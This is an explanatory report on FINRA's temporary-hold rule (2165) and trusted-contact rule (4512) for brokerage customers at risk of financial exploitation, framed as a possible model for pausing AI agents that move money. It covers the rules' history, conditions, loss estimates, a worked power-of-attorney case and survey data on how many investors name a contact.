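# Temporary transaction holds and trusted contacts at brokerage firms, and what they offer as a model for pausing AI agents

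## What problem were transaction holds and trusted contacts meant to solve?

A temporary hold is a brokerage firm's time-limited refusal to carry out an instruction on a customer's account because the firm suspects that someone is exploiting the customer. A trusted contact is a person the customer names in advance for the firm to call about such concerns, and who gains no authority over the account. In the United States, holds rest mainly on Rule 2165 and trusted contacts on Rule 4512 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for brokerage firms. State statutes cover some of the same ground. FINRA had older people in mind, but the same problem arises whenever a firm receives an instruction in proper form from someone entitled to give it and has reason to think that carrying it out will cause serious harm. AI agents, meaning software that orders payments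 or trades on a person's behalf, now raise a similar problem, so the brokerage rules are worth studying as a precedent.

Suppose an 80-year-old customer calls her broker and tells him to sell her shares and wire the proceeds, $300,000, to a bank account he has never seen. She has never withdrawn more than a few thousand dollars. She wants the money sent today and won't say what it is for, and the broker can hear a man in the room telling her what to answer. He has known her for fifteen years and thinks someone is robbing her, but he can't prove it.

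Her call contains two instructions. The order to sell is a transaction, in which the firm sells her shares on the market and puts the cash in her account. The wire is a disbursement because it takes money out of the account. A request to move the whole account to another firm also counts as a disbursement. A bad sale may cost her tax and a market gain, but she still has the money, whereas after the wire the firm can only ask the receiving bank for help. Sometimes an "introducing" firm deals with the customer while a "clearing" firm holds her assets, so the people who suspect something may not be able to stop the money themselves.

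The broker (FINRA's term is "registered representative") is often the first to notice a problem, but the firm decides what to do. FINRA examines and disciplines firms and brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA and approves its rules. Each state also has a securities regulator, which licenses firms and brokers and enforces state securities law. None of these has much authority over the man in the room, who is a matter for the police or for adult protective services (APS), the state or local agencies that investigate abuse, neglect and exploitation of older or impaired adults.

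### The firm's bind before 2018

Until February 2018, no FINRA rule expressly allowed a firm to delay a suspicious wire while it investigated, and several rules could be read to forbid it. Rule 2010 requires high standards of commercial honor, and a firm that ignored a customer's lawful order could be accused of violating it. Rule 2150 forbids improper use of a customer's money or securities, which could describe keeping cash that she has asked for. Rule 11870 governs the transfer of accounts between firms and requires the old firm to release the account promptly. Rule 2165 now gives firms that meet its conditions a safe harbor, or protection, from these three rules, as FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11* explains. The list is good evidence of what firms feared. FINRA might not have brought a case against a firm for stopping a $300,000 theft, but a compliance officer with the customer on the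 phone had no rule to cite that expressly permitted a hold.

The old duties had good reasons behind them. A firm earns money on the assets it keeps, so it has an incentive to delay customers who want to leave. A separate FINRA rule forbids firms from interfering with account transfers during a dispute with a departing broker. FINRA repeated that prohibition when it announced the hold rule, and added that it would look closely at any firm with an unusually large number of holds. Customers are also entitled to make bad decisions with their own money, so an 80-year-old may give $300,000 to a nephew her broker dislikes.

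But following her instruction could ruin her. A 35-year-old worker who loses her savings has decades of wages ahead. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) points out that older investors often live on a fixed income drawn from a lifetime of saving and have little or no means of making up a large loss. Yet obeying was the safer course for the firm, at least on paper, because the instruction came from the person entitled to give it. The firm therefore had the weakest reason to stop the theft, even though it was best placed to see it.

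The obvious middle course was to call her daughter, but the firm had to consider privacy law. Regulation S-P, an SEC rule, limits what a financial firm may disclose about a customer to outsiders. Its exceptions include disclosure with the customer's consent and disclosure to protect against fraud, and the SEC relied on these when it confirmed that calls to a trusted contact would comply. A firm that phoned the daughter in 2016 might therefore have complied with the law, but it would have been relying on its own reading of the fraud exception, with only a suspicion to support it. It also might not have known that the customer had a daughter or how to reach her. Rule 4512 deals with both problems before anyone is under pressure. When the customer opens the account, the firm asks her for a name and tells her in writing what it may discuss with that person.

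### Three sources of harm

The man in the room could be any of several people, and the right response depends on which.

A customer who orders a transfer may be following the instructions of a stranger, perhaps one on a second telephone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, describes a typical case from May 2024. An older adult received an email that claimed to be from the FTC, called the number in it, and wired $75,000 as the person who answered instructed. The victim quickly realized the mistake, and an FBI team reached the receiving bank in time to freeze the whole sum. In another case that the FTC (2025) recounts, the thief took over the account and sent a $50,000 wire himself. That case is legally simpler, because the customer never gave an instruction and the firm owes the thief nothing. It is harder to protect a customer who gives the order herself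 and means it, since she is sure of her decision and asking her to confirm it does little good. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the FBI warned 10,143 people that an investment they had been offered was a scam, and 77% of them had not known, according to National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Report on Older-Adult Consumer Fraud*.

The person behind the request may instead be a relative or a caregiver. The customer may know that she does not want to send the money, but say that she does because she depends on him for her meals. FINRA's definition of financial exploitation covers this case because it includes gaining control of a person's assets through "deception, intimidation or undue influence". A firm that suspects a stranger's scam would naturally call the customer's son, but it can't safely do so if he is behind the request. The trusted contact could also be the exploiter, and FINRA lists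 as a possible red flag a request to replace a close family member in that role with a third party unknown to the firm.

The last possibility is that he holds a power of attorney, a signed document that lets him act for her. He then does not need to coach her on the telephone, because he can send the instruction himself. Although its purpose is wrong, the instruction will be valid on its face and will pass all the firm's checks of identity and authority, because he is who he claims to be and has the authority to act. FINRA's definition mentions powers of attorney and guardianships by name for this reason. The firm's best source here is the customer herself, if she still has the capacity to follow what he is doing, whereas in a stranger's scam she is the one person the firm cannot persuade.

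The firm's own broker can also be the thief, so FINRA advises firms to leave a broker they suspect out of the discussion.

### How large the losses are

In 2025, people aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)'s Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). They reported losses of $7.7 billion, out of $20.9 billion for complainants of all ages. Their complaints rose by 37% in a year and their losses by 59%, according to the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform. The trade publication HousingWire reports that their average loss was $38,500 and that more than 12,400 of them lost over $100,000 each.

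The FTC's figure for the same year and age group is much lower, a little over $3 billion, up from about $600 million in 2020. Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, also gives the agency's estimate of the true cost, $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion. Official figures for a single year therefore differ by a factor of about forty.

Part of the gap between the two reported totals comes from how the agencies count complaints. The FTC leaves IC3 complaints out of its breakdowns by age because IC3 uses different age bands, according to the FTC's report on 2024. The FTC also can count people as "older" only if they state their age, and only about 46% of fraud reports in 2025 included one. The two totals therefore come from largely separate sets of complaints, but adding them would be a mistake because one victim can complain to both agencies.

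The estimates are a different kind of number. Most victims tell no agency, so the FTC takes the reported losses and divides them by the share of losses that it thinks people report. The shares come from a 2020 study by Devesh Raval, *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, which compared the victims named in the records of nine FTC cases with the complaints on file about the same companies. About 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. For 2024, the latest year for which the FTC's full working is at hand, the calculation for all ages goes like this (the rows are rounded):

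| Size of loss | Reported losses | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | ÷ 2.0% = $7.7 billion | ÷ 2.0% = $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | ÷ 6.7% = $11.8 billion | ÷ 6.7% = $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | ÷ 100% = $11.8 billion | ÷ 6.7% = $176 billion |
| Total | about $12.8 billion | $31.3 billion | $195.9 billion |

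The older group's share comes to $10.1 billion on the low estimate and $81.5 billion on the high one. The whole difference comes from the third row, people who lost $10,000 or more. They made up 13% of those who reported a loss and accounted for 93% of the money, so the total depends heavily on how many people with such large losses report them, which nobody knows. The high estimate applies Raval's rate well beyond his data, since none of his nine cases had an average loss as high as $10,000. The low estimate assumes that every victim of a large fraud reported it and is in the FTC's database. That is hard to believe when the FBI alone logged $16.6 billion of losses for 2024, more than the FTC's entire total (though the FBI's figure includes losses by businesses). The FTC concedes in the newest edition of its report that "the scale of underreporting, particularly when losses are high, is not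 well understood" (quoted in Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*).

Other assumptions produce different estimates. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, starts from the FBI's $7.7 billion, assumes that 14% of victims report to law enforcement, and arrives at $55 billion. It notes that some studies find reporting rates of 4% to 5%, which would put the same losses above $150 billion. When FINRA asked the SEC in August 2026 to approve longer holds, it cited the FTC's $81.5 billion estimate for 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). The FTC's range for that year ran from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that the government produce one common estimate of scam losses, but the FBI disagreed with the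 recommendation.

The distribution of fraud losses matters more for holds than the total. In 2025, losses of $100,000 or more made up 6% of older adults' loss reports to the FTC but 70% of the money lost, according to IBTimes UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025*. Even among people aged 80 and over, the median reported loss was only $2,000. A small number of people lose most of what they have, often in a few large payments, so a firm that can stop one large payment for a few weeks is at least addressing the losses that account for most of the money.

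All of these figures have two limitations. They cover every kind of account and payment, from gift cards to cryptocurrency, so they measure the threat to older people rather than the amount taken from brokerage accounts. They also come from complaints about internet crime and consumer fraud, which are overwhelmingly about strangers. Either database will seldom include a nephew who pressures his aunt for money or a power-of-attorney agent who takes money for himself, so the figures people cite in support of the rules almost entirely omit two of the three sources of harm that the rules address.

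### Where the rules came from

The states acted first. Washington passed a law in 2010 that let financial institutions, including brokerage firms, delay a suspicious payment from a vulnerable adult's account, and Delaware and Missouri followed in 2014 and 2015. A firm with customers across the country therefore had legal protection for such delays in only a few states. In January 2016 the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state and provincial securities regulators, adopted a model act for other legislatures to copy.

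FINRA was pursuing a similar approach. It had opened a telephone helpline for older investors in April 2015 and concluded from the calls that firms needed a quicker way to respond to suspected exploitation. It sent its proposal to the SEC in 2016, the SEC approved it in February 2017, and both the hold rule, Rule 2165, and the trusted-contact requirement took effect on February 5, 2018. FINRA calls Rule 2165 the first uniform national standard for such holds. The original rule covered only disbursements, so the firm in the example could have held the 80-year-old's wire but would have had no protection under the rule for refusing to sell her shares. FINRA left transactions for a later rulemaking and has since extended the rule to cover them.

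## How does a hold under FINRA Rule 2165 work?

The version of Rule 2165 now in force took effect on March 17, 2022. It lets a brokerage firm refuse to carry out an instruction for up to 55 business days if the firm meets certain conditions at the start and further ones as the hold continues. FINRA (2026) has asked the SEC to amend the rule again and to add a Rule 2166 on temporary delays for suspected fraud against customers of any age.

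### Whom and what the rule covers

Rule 2165 applies to "specified adults", who include anyone aged 65 or older, regardless of health or judgment. A younger adult qualifies only if the firm reasonably believes that a mental or physical impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The firm can base that belief on what its staff have seen in their dealings with the customer, without a diagnosis. But when FINRA announced the original rule, it warned that a firm may not ignore contrary evidence, such as a court order.

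NASAA wanted the rule to cover anyone whom state law treats as vulnerable. FINRA declined because the group of protected customers would then have varied by state, according to the SEC's order approving the rule, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2017). Rule 2165 therefore doesn't cover a healthy 50-year-old in the middle of a romance scam.

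Next, the suspected wrong must fit the definition of financial exploitation. The definition covers any wrongful or unauthorized taking, withholding, appropriation or use of the customer's money or securities. It also covers any act or omission to gain control of the customer's property through deception, intimidation or undue influence, or to "convert" it, a legal term for treating someone else's property as one's own.

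A firm can't place a hold under Rule 2165 just because a customer shows bad judgment. Suppose a man with early dementia decides, with nobody prompting him, to put all his savings into one speculative stock. His impairment may make him a specified adult, but no one is exploiting him, so the firm can't use the rule to stop the trade. Two commenters asked FINRA to extend the safe harbor to diminished capacity. FINRA agreed the problem was important and pointed out that the firm could call the trusted contact, but it left the rule as it was.

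Finally, the firm must reasonably believe that exploitation "has occurred, is occurring, has been attempted, or will be attempted". The last phrase allows a firm to act before anyone has tried to take the money. The rule does not define how much evidence makes a belief reasonable, and this drew the only outright objection among the 21 comment letters the SEC received in 2016. Cornell Law School's securities clinic called the standard "too low relative to the potential harm to a customer" who cannot access her money, and predicted that firms would place holds as their default response to any concern. FINRA replied that firms needed a defined way to respond and protection from rules that might discourage them from responding. That is a good argument for having a rule, but it doesn't address how much evidence a firm should need before placing a hold.

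### Placing the hold

Only people in supervisory, compliance or legal roles may place, end or extend a hold, so the broker who takes a customer's call cannot place one. The firm's written procedures must list the authorized people by job title. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group, wanted firms to be able to add other staff who review older customers' cases. FINRA refused, saying that a hold is a serious step that may damage the firm's relationship with the customer. The person who places the hold need not know the customer. FINRA's first draft would have required that person's role to relate to the account. FINRA's proposal in the Federal Register (2016) explains that it dropped this requirement after firms pointed out that many of them send older customers' cases to a central team.

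FINRA encourages firms to try to resolve the matter with the customer before placing a hold, unless they reasonably believe that trying would cause her more harm. If that fails, the officer may hold the suspicious disbursement or transaction, and the money or securities stay in the customer's account during the hold. The officer may also hold a transfer between two accounts at the same firm, for example from a customer's account to a friend's.

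A firm must judge each instruction separately and may not freeze a whole account because of one doubtful wire. Regular bills, such as mortgage and assisted-living payments, must still go through, even when the doubtful instruction covers everything in the account, such as a request to transfer it to another firm. Some firms find it easier operationally to restrict the entire account and then release legitimate payments one at a time. FINRA's published answers to firms' questions allow this if the firm has procedures reasonably designed to let those payments through. A firm that blocks payments it has no reason to suspect cannot claim the safe harbor. This may be the rule's most important limit for an older customer, who could lose her home if her whole account were frozen for eleven weeks.

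Within two business days of placing a hold, the firm must notify the trusted contact and everyone authorized to transact business on the account, including the customer, and give the reason for the hold. A letter, an email or a telephone message is enough, even if nobody answers in time. The firm may skip anyone who is unavailable. A trusted contact counts as unavailable if the customer never named one, the firm can't reach the person, or the person refuses the role.

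The firm also need not notify anyone it reasonably believes is involved in the exploitation. In the proposal FINRA filed with the SEC, this exception applied only to trusted contacts. A firm that suspected an agent with power of attorney would have had to tell him about the hold and the reason for it, because he has authority over the account. SIFMA and the brokerage firm LPL objected, and FINRA extended the exception to everyone with authority over the account.

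FINRA has since interpreted the exception broadly. A firm that reasonably suspects an authorized person or trusted contact may be involved, but needs more time to find out, can withhold that person's notice while it investigates. If the investigation clears the person, the firm should then send the notice. The exception does not let a firm keep the hold from the customer herself. She has authority over the account, so the firm must notify her unless she is unavailable.

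A firm can place the hold before it notifies anyone. When one commenter worried that a firm might have trouble finding everyone in time, FINRA described the notice as a "post-hold obligation." But timely notice is one of the rule's conditions for the hold, so a firm that forgets to send it risks losing its safe harbor.

The last condition is that the firm must immediately start an internal review of the facts behind its belief. The rule does not prescribe how to conduct the review. Under FINRA's guidance, the firm should weigh an objection from the customer or the trusted contact against its other information, but the objection is not decisive. This is sensible when a scammer has persuaded the customer, because her insistence that all is well is then a result of the deception. It also means that a competent customer can explain good reasons for her instruction and still not get her money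 that day.

### How long a hold lasts

The time limits run in business days from the date on which the firm first placed the hold. FINRA's rule text allows three periods:

| Period | Latest end | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 business days | Day 15 | Reasonable belief, notice and an immediate review |
| Next 10 business days | Day 25 | The review supports the firm's belief |
| Next 30 business days | Day 55 | The review supports the belief, and the firm has reported it to a state regulator, a state agency or a court |

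These are maximum periods. A fund-industry group asked FINRA to add a requirement that firms end a hold as soon as their review no longer supports the belief. FINRA declined but said it would expect firms to do so. The obligation to release the money early therefore comes from that expectation and from the rule's requirement of a reasonable belief.

The firm decides on both extensions itself. NASAA had asked that a regulator approve any hold beyond the first 15 business days, but FINRA rejected the idea. For the last 30 days, the firm must have reported the case to an outside authority, but the authority doesn't have to agree or even reply. The report does ensure that someone outside the firm knows about the case and has the power to intervene.

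A state regulator, a state agency such as APS, or a court can end a hold at any time or extend it. FINRA's first draft gave this power only to courts, but FINRA added the state bodies because they help deal with exploitation. An agency can extend a hold by request, without a formal order. The firm must keep a record of the request but need not report it to FINRA. The rule sets no maximum for these extensions, so the 55-day limit applies only to how long a firm can keep a hold in place on its own authority.

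If nobody extends the hold, it expires, and the rule does not require the firm to carry out the wire or cancel it. But the safe harbor ends with the hold, and the firm's ordinary duties apply again. Unless it has another legal ground for refusing the instruction, the firm is in the same position as before the rule took effect in 2018. If the instruction was to sell, the price will have moved during the hold. The rule does not provide for compensation if the customer loses money because of the delay.

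### What changed in 2022

The 2022 amendments extended the rule from disbursements to transactions and added the final 30-day period.

Six commenters had asked FINRA to include transactions in the original rule. In its reply, as the SEC summarized it, FINRA did not explain why it left them out. Two likely reasons are that the NASAA model act, which FINRA was trying to align its rule with, does not cover transactions either, and that holding the wire already stops the money from leaving.

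In practice, holding the wire did not always protect the customer. FINRA's *Proposed Rule Change to Amend Rule 2165 (Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults)* (2021) lists harms a sale can cause even if the proceeds never leave the account. The customer may owe tax on the gain or pay a surrender charge (a fee for cashing in certain products early). If she has sold a fund that no longer accepts new investors, she can't buy it back. An exploiter with control of the account can also trade in risky or illiquid securities without asking for a withdrawal, and in that case the firm had nothing it could hold under the old rule.

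By February 2022, 22 states, together home to more than half of the US population, already allowed firms to hold transactions as well as disbursements, according to FINRA's announcement of the amendments to Rule 2165. The amendments gave firms a national standard.

It also raised a question about "best execution", a firm's duty to seek the most favorable terms reasonably available for a customer's order. A firm that holds an order for weeks does not appear to be doing that. FINRA answered by citing a 2020 bulletin in which SEC staff reminded firms that no securities law or FINRA rule requires them to accept an order whose legal or compliance risks they consider unacceptable. The bulletin concerned low-priced securities, so FINRA was applying its principle to a rather different situation.

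FINRA added the 30 days because firms, APS representatives and others told it that state investigations often outlasted the original limit. NASAA, whose members include some of the regulators who receive the reports, wanted to keep the limit at 25 business days, as in its model act. FINRA's first draft, in 2015, allowed two periods of 15 business days, but FINRA cut the second to 10 after commenters complained about delays to customers' money.

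### Protection without a duty

Rule 2165 permits holds but does not require them. A firm that reasonably believes a customer is being financially exploited may still send a wire transfer without breaking this rule. Three commenters, all representing investors, asked FINRA to require a hold in such cases, but FINRA left the decision to the firm.

If a firm meets the conditions, it and its staff get a safe harbor from the three FINRA rules that had made firms hesitate before 2018. A customer can still sue or bring an arbitration claim over a hold, although some states grant immunity under their own laws. A customer's complaint about a hold can also appear on the broker's registration record, where the broker may add an explanation.

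The safe harbor also does not cover a decision to release the money. FINRA acknowledged in its 2016 proposal that a customer who had lost money might cite the new rule in a claim against a firm that had failed to place a hold. It tried to reduce this risk by stating in the rule that firms have no duty to place one. A firm that suspects exploitation can therefore still face a claim whether or not it places a hold, but if it does place one, it can now cite a rule that allowed it.

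A firm that relies on Rule 2165 must have written procedures for identifying, escalating and reporting suspected exploitation, and must develop and document training for its staff. An investor-rights clinic at Pace University asked FINRA to require such procedures of every firm, but FINRA declined because holds are optional. A firm can therefore avoid these duties by never placing a hold under the rule, which is an odd incentive for a measure meant to encourage intervention.

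The firm must also keep a record of each hold that includes the customer's request, the finding that justified the hold, the name and title of the person who authorized it, the notices, the internal review, and the reasons for any extension, including contacts with state authorities or courts. FINRA can ask for this record at any time, but the rule does not require firms to report holds to FINRA as they place them.

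### A power-of-attorney agent asks for $60,000

An 84-year-old widower signed a power of attorney three years ago that lets his nephew manage his investments. His daughter is his trusted contact. His account pays his assisted-living facility $5,000 a month and includes $60,000 in a fund that has since closed to new investors. On a Monday, the nephew emails the firm an order to sell the fund and wire the $60,000 to his own bank account.

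The power of attorney is genuine and applies to both instructions. An agent acting under one can have an honest reason to pay himself, such as having covered the widower's medical bills. But the widower told his broker last month that he was keeping the fund for his daughter. When the broker calls the nephew about the wire, the nephew first says it will pay for his uncle's care, then says it is a loan.

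**Day 0.** The broker takes the case to a compliance officer whose title is on the firm's list. The officer tries to reach the widower, but he is asleep. She decides she has grounds for a reasonable belief and holds both the sale and the wire. Under the pre-2022 rule she could have held only the wire, and the widower would have lost his place in the closed fund. She records her reasons and opens the review the same day. The $5,000 payment to the facility, due that week, goes out as usual.

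**Day 2 (Wednesday).** By the end of the day the firm must have notified the widower and his daughter of the hold and the reason for it. The nephew has authority over the account and would normally be notified too, but the firm leaves him out because he is the suspect. A letter to the widower would satisfy the rule, but if the nephew collects his uncle's mail, he would be the one to read it, so the officer telephones the facility and speaks to the widower directly.

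If the widower had named his nephew as his trusted contact, which FINRA allows, the firm could have withheld both of the nephew's notices, and the daughter would have had no right to a notice. FINRA's first draft would have required the firm to contact an immediate family member in that situation, but it removed the requirement after commenters raised privacy and practical objections.

**Day 15 (three weeks after the email).** The officer must now end or extend the hold. Suppose the nephew has sent receipts for $60,000 of care he paid for, and the facility and the widower both confirm them. The firm should then lift the hold as soon as it is satisfied, even if that is before day 15, and send the nephew the notice it had withheld. If instead the widower says he never agreed to a loan and the facility has no record of unpaid bills, the review supports the officer's belief, and she can extend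 the hold by 10 business days without asking anyone outside the firm.

**Day 25 (five weeks).** The firm can continue the hold only if it has reported its belief to a state authority or a court. The officer reported the case to APS on day 16, so she extends the hold by up to 30 business days, even though APS has not reached a conclusion. If she had not reported it outside the firm, the hold would have expired on day 25, however strong her evidence.

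**Day 55 (eleven weeks).** By now the widower, if he still has legal capacity, may have revoked the power of attorney, or a court may have taken it away from the nephew. The firm could not have done either, and either would leave the nephew with no authority to repeat his request. If APS needs more time, it can ask the firm to keep the hold in place, even by telephone, as long as the firm keeps a record of the request.

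If none of this has happened, the hold expires, and the officer must decide whether to send $60,000 to the nephew she believes is stealing it. She has some support for continuing to refuse the sale, because the SEC staff bulletin says firms need not accept an order they consider too risky. But that may not apply to a wire of money already in the account. If the $60,000 had been in cash from the start, she would have had to pay the nephew or refuse him without the protection of Rule 2165.

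## What can a trusted contact do, and does naming one help?

The compliance officer in the widower's case could tell the widower's daughter about the hold because he had named her as his trusted contact. More than half of American investors say they have named nobody, so an officer would often have no one to call. In August 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to approve two changes that it hopes will lead more investors to name a contact. It is much less clear how much money the contacts save, because the survey figures FINRA cites show how many people have named one, not how much loss was prevented.

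### What Rule 4512 requires

Rule 4512 covers every customer account except institutional ones, whatever the customer's age. When a customer opens an account, the firm must make reasonable efforts to obtain the name and contact details of a trusted contact aged 18 or over. Under FINRA's 2017 guidance, asking the customer is ordinarily enough, and the firm can open the account even if the customer doesn't name anyone.

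When the requirement took effect in February 2018, firms could wait to approach each existing customer until they next updated that customer's records. An SEC rule requires these updates periodically for many accounts. NASAA (2026), commenting on FINRA's latest proposals, mentions update letters that go out every 36 months.

Whenever a firm asks a customer to name a trusted contact, it must also tell her in writing that it may call that person and disclose information about her account for certain purposes. The firm may do this to address possible financial exploitation, or to check how to reach the customer, how her health is, and who, if anyone, has legal authority over her affairs, such as a guardian, a trustee or a power-of-attorney agent. It may also do so for any purpose that Rule 2165 permits, such as giving notice of a hold. These purposes don't include answering a son who calls to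 ask how his mother's shares are doing. The firm must provide the statement even if the customer names nobody, since it may help her decide whether to name someone.

A firm does not have to tell a trusted contact that the customer has named them, or call them except to give notice after placing a hold. A firm that sends a suspicious wire without calling anyone has not broken Rule 4512.

### A contact has no power over the account

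A trusted contact can't place or cancel orders or withdraw money. This differs from a power-of-attorney agent, who can sell the customer's shares and wire the proceeds, within the limits of the document the customer signed. FINRA stresses in its material for investors that naming someone a trusted contact does not make that person a guardian, trustee or executor.

The contact can't end a hold either, because the firm decides how much to rely on what he tells it. The written statement allows the firm to share account information with him but doesn't give him a right to see it.

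This makes naming a contact a small commitment. A customer unwilling to sign a power of attorney can give her brother's telephone number without losing control over her money, and a dishonest brother gains much less than he would with a power of attorney. But an honest brother who is certain she is about to lose her savings can only try to persuade her or the firm.

The same person can be both a customer's trusted contact and her agent under a power of attorney, but then the firm has no independent contact to ask if the agent acts suspiciously. A customer who has signed a power of attorney is therefore better protected if she names someone else as her trusted contact.

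### How a call could help

The simplest use of a trusted contact is to find a customer who has stopped answering. If several letters and calls have failed, the firm can ask the contact, who may know that she has moved or is in hospital. The contact may also know that a court has appointed a guardian or that she has revoked a power of attorney. Either would change whose instructions the firm should follow.

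Calls about suspected fraud are harder. In *Who Do You Want Watching Out for You?*, newspaper columnist Julie Jason (2026) cites a law firm's list of warning signs that could prompt such a call. They include sudden requests for large withdrawals, sales of securities the customer has held for years, wires to foreign accounts, and a customer who seems fearful or secretive.

Suppose a stranger on a second phone is coaching the 80-year-old who wants to wire $300,000. He has told her that her savings are in danger and that she must not tell anyone. The FBI warns that scammers commonly create "a false sense of urgency or isolation". The broker can do little about her isolation himself, because the scammer may have told her that the brokerage is part of the problem. But her daughter can go to the house and sit with her while she hangs up.

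Some indirect evidence suggests that this kind of conversation works. FINRA cites a 2023 study in which Marguerite DeLiema, Yiting Li and Gary Mottola surveyed 1,375 American and Canadian consumers who had reported scams. Those who knew about fraud before a scammer approached them were less likely to lose money, across nearly all types of scam. But a daughter who explains the scheme to a mother who already believes in it has a harder job, and the study doesn't show how often she would succeed.

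A trusted contact can also help in cases that Rule 2165 doesn't cover. If the healthy 50-year-old in a romance scam has named his sister, the firm can call her. If the man with early dementia who wants to put everything into one stock has named a contact, the firm can call that person too.

When a hold is available, the hold and the trusted contact work best together. A wire can leave the same afternoon the customer requests it, and a daughter named as the contact may not see her messages until the evening. A hold gives the firm time to reach her, and she can then provide information the firm needs to decide whether to keep the hold in place.

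### How a call could fail

A firm may not be able to reach the trusted contact. Ronald Long and Thomas Mierswa, consultants who have spent two decades helping financial firms protect older clients, mention this difficulty as one reason to allow firms longer delays. Telephone numbers go out of date, and contacts die. Contacts who don't know they were named may also hang up, because an unexpected call about their mother's money from someone claiming to be from her brokerage sounds very much like a scam.

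Even when the firm reaches the trusted contact, that person may know little about the customer's finances. A daughter might say that her mother has talked about helping a friend buy a house, without knowing that the friend is a man her mother met online. Reassured by her honest answer, the firm might release money it would otherwise have held.

The worst case is that the contact is the person exploiting the customer. Customers name people close to them, who are well placed to take their money. If the firm calls, the thief learns that it is suspicious and probably which payment caught its attention. He can then coach the customer on what to say or move her money from an account at another institution.

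FINRA addresses part of this risk by letting a firm withhold notice from a contact it suspects, and by warning about customers who replace a relative with a stranger. Both protections depend on the firm noticing something about the contact. They don't protect a customer from a son who was honest when he was named eight years ago but has since run up debts the firm doesn't know about.

NASAA also suggests that firms should be able to confirm that the person on the phone is the contact the customer named before telling him anything, and that FINRA could allow or encourage customers to name a second contact in case the first is unreachable or compromised. NASAA says a firm that can't reach either the customer or her contact could take its concerns to a supervisor or the authorities and record what it did. Naming a second contact seems the more valuable precaution, because a firm with doubts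 about the son could call someone else instead of giving up on reaching a trusted contact. The drawback is that one more person may learn about the customer's finances.

Finally, the firm may have a good contact on file and not use it. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokerage firms, says that in its experience this happens "all too often", and calls contacts that firms never use "window dressing". Its members meet customers after the money has gone, so they would rarely see a case in which a firm called the daughter and stopped the wire. Their experience shows that firms sometimes fail to call, but we can't use it to estimate how often.

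### How many investors have named someone

The best figures come from a survey that the FINRA Foundation, FINRA's investor-education arm, funds every three years. *Investors in the United States* (Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,861 adults who took it online between July and December 2024. All had investments outside retirement accounts, as about a third of American adults do. The researchers weighted the results by age and education to match that group.

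| Question | Respondents | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Have you authorized a trusted contact for any of your investment accounts?" | All | 42% | 53% | 5% |
| "Do you recall being asked to name a trusted contact for your investment accounts?" | Those without one | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| "Would you be willing to name a trusted contact for your investment accounts?" | Those without one | 49% | 28% | 22% |

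The share of investors with a trusted contact rose from 36% in 2018 to 38% in 2021 and 42% in 2024. If everyone who said they were willing to name a contact had done so, the share would have been about 68%. Only about 15% of all investors had no contact and said they were unwilling to name one.

Judging by these answers, the main obstacle is that firms don't ask. About 43% of all investors had no contact and didn't remember being asked for one, while only about 5% remembered being asked and still had none. According to NASAA, FINRA said in its oversight reports for 2025 and 2026 that its examiners had found some firms not making reasonable attempts to obtain contacts, including one that left the question out of its 36-month letter. Other firms asked for a name but didn't provide the written statement explaining when they might call that person. PIABA says that FINRA has never brought a public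 enforcement case over a firm's failure to seek or use trusted contacts.

Still, 81% surely overstates how many of these people were never asked. The question may have been one optional line on a long form, and many investors don't remember or understand such paperwork. In the same survey, only 51% remembered receiving any disclosures about their investments, and 41% of people who owned mutual funds or exchange-traded funds said they paid no fund fees. About half of the respondents had been investing for ten years or more, so they started before Rule 4512 required firms to ask, and a firm could have waited until it next updated their records to do so.

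The 42% may also be too high. In 2018, the year the requirement took effect, 36% of investors already said they had authorized a contact, even though firms were only beginning to ask existing customers. Some firms may have started early, but some respondents were probably thinking of a joint owner, a beneficiary or a power-of-attorney agent, particularly since the question uses the word "authorized". Nobody checked the answers against firms' records, and Lin and colleagues warn that self-reports are a better guide to what investors believe than to exactly what they have done.

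The survey question covered "any" account, so an investor with a contact on a small account and none on a large one counts as a yes. The published results for this question also aren't broken down by age, so they don't show how many of the oldest investors, who can least afford to lose a large sum to fraud, have a trusted contact.

The share of customers with a trusted contact differs greatly by how they trade. Among those who often trade through a broker or someone else at their firm, 70% had a contact, compared with 39% of those who often trade on a website or an app. (Some people do both and appear in both groups.) A broker can explain what the contact is for and answer questions. Customers who rarely speak to anyone at the firm are the least likely to have a contact, and no broker will hear them behaving oddly on the phone.

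### Whether contacts prevent losses

For a trusted contact to help, the firm has to suspect something and call, and the contact has to answer and be honest. Then either the customer has to listen to the contact, or the contact has to tell the firm something that justifies a hold. The FINRA Foundation's survey does not cover any of these steps.

An example with invented numbers shows why the later stages matter. Suppose firms suspect fraud against 100 customers, 42 of whom have a trusted contact. The firms call in half of those 42 cases, or 21. They reach an honest contact three times out of four, and half of the conversations stop the payment. Trusted contacts would then save about 8 of the 100 customers. If every willing investor named someone, 68 of the 100 would have a contact, and about 13 would be saved. If adoption stayed at 42% but firms called every time, about 16 would be saved.

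Persuading firms always to call trusted contacts would do more than getting every willing investor to name one, but only if firms now call in fewer than about 62% of the cases where they could. FINRA's notice on the 2026 proposals gives no figure for how often firms call. That figure would be useful to collect, because FINRA's two amendments to Rule 4512 are aimed mainly at getting more names on file.

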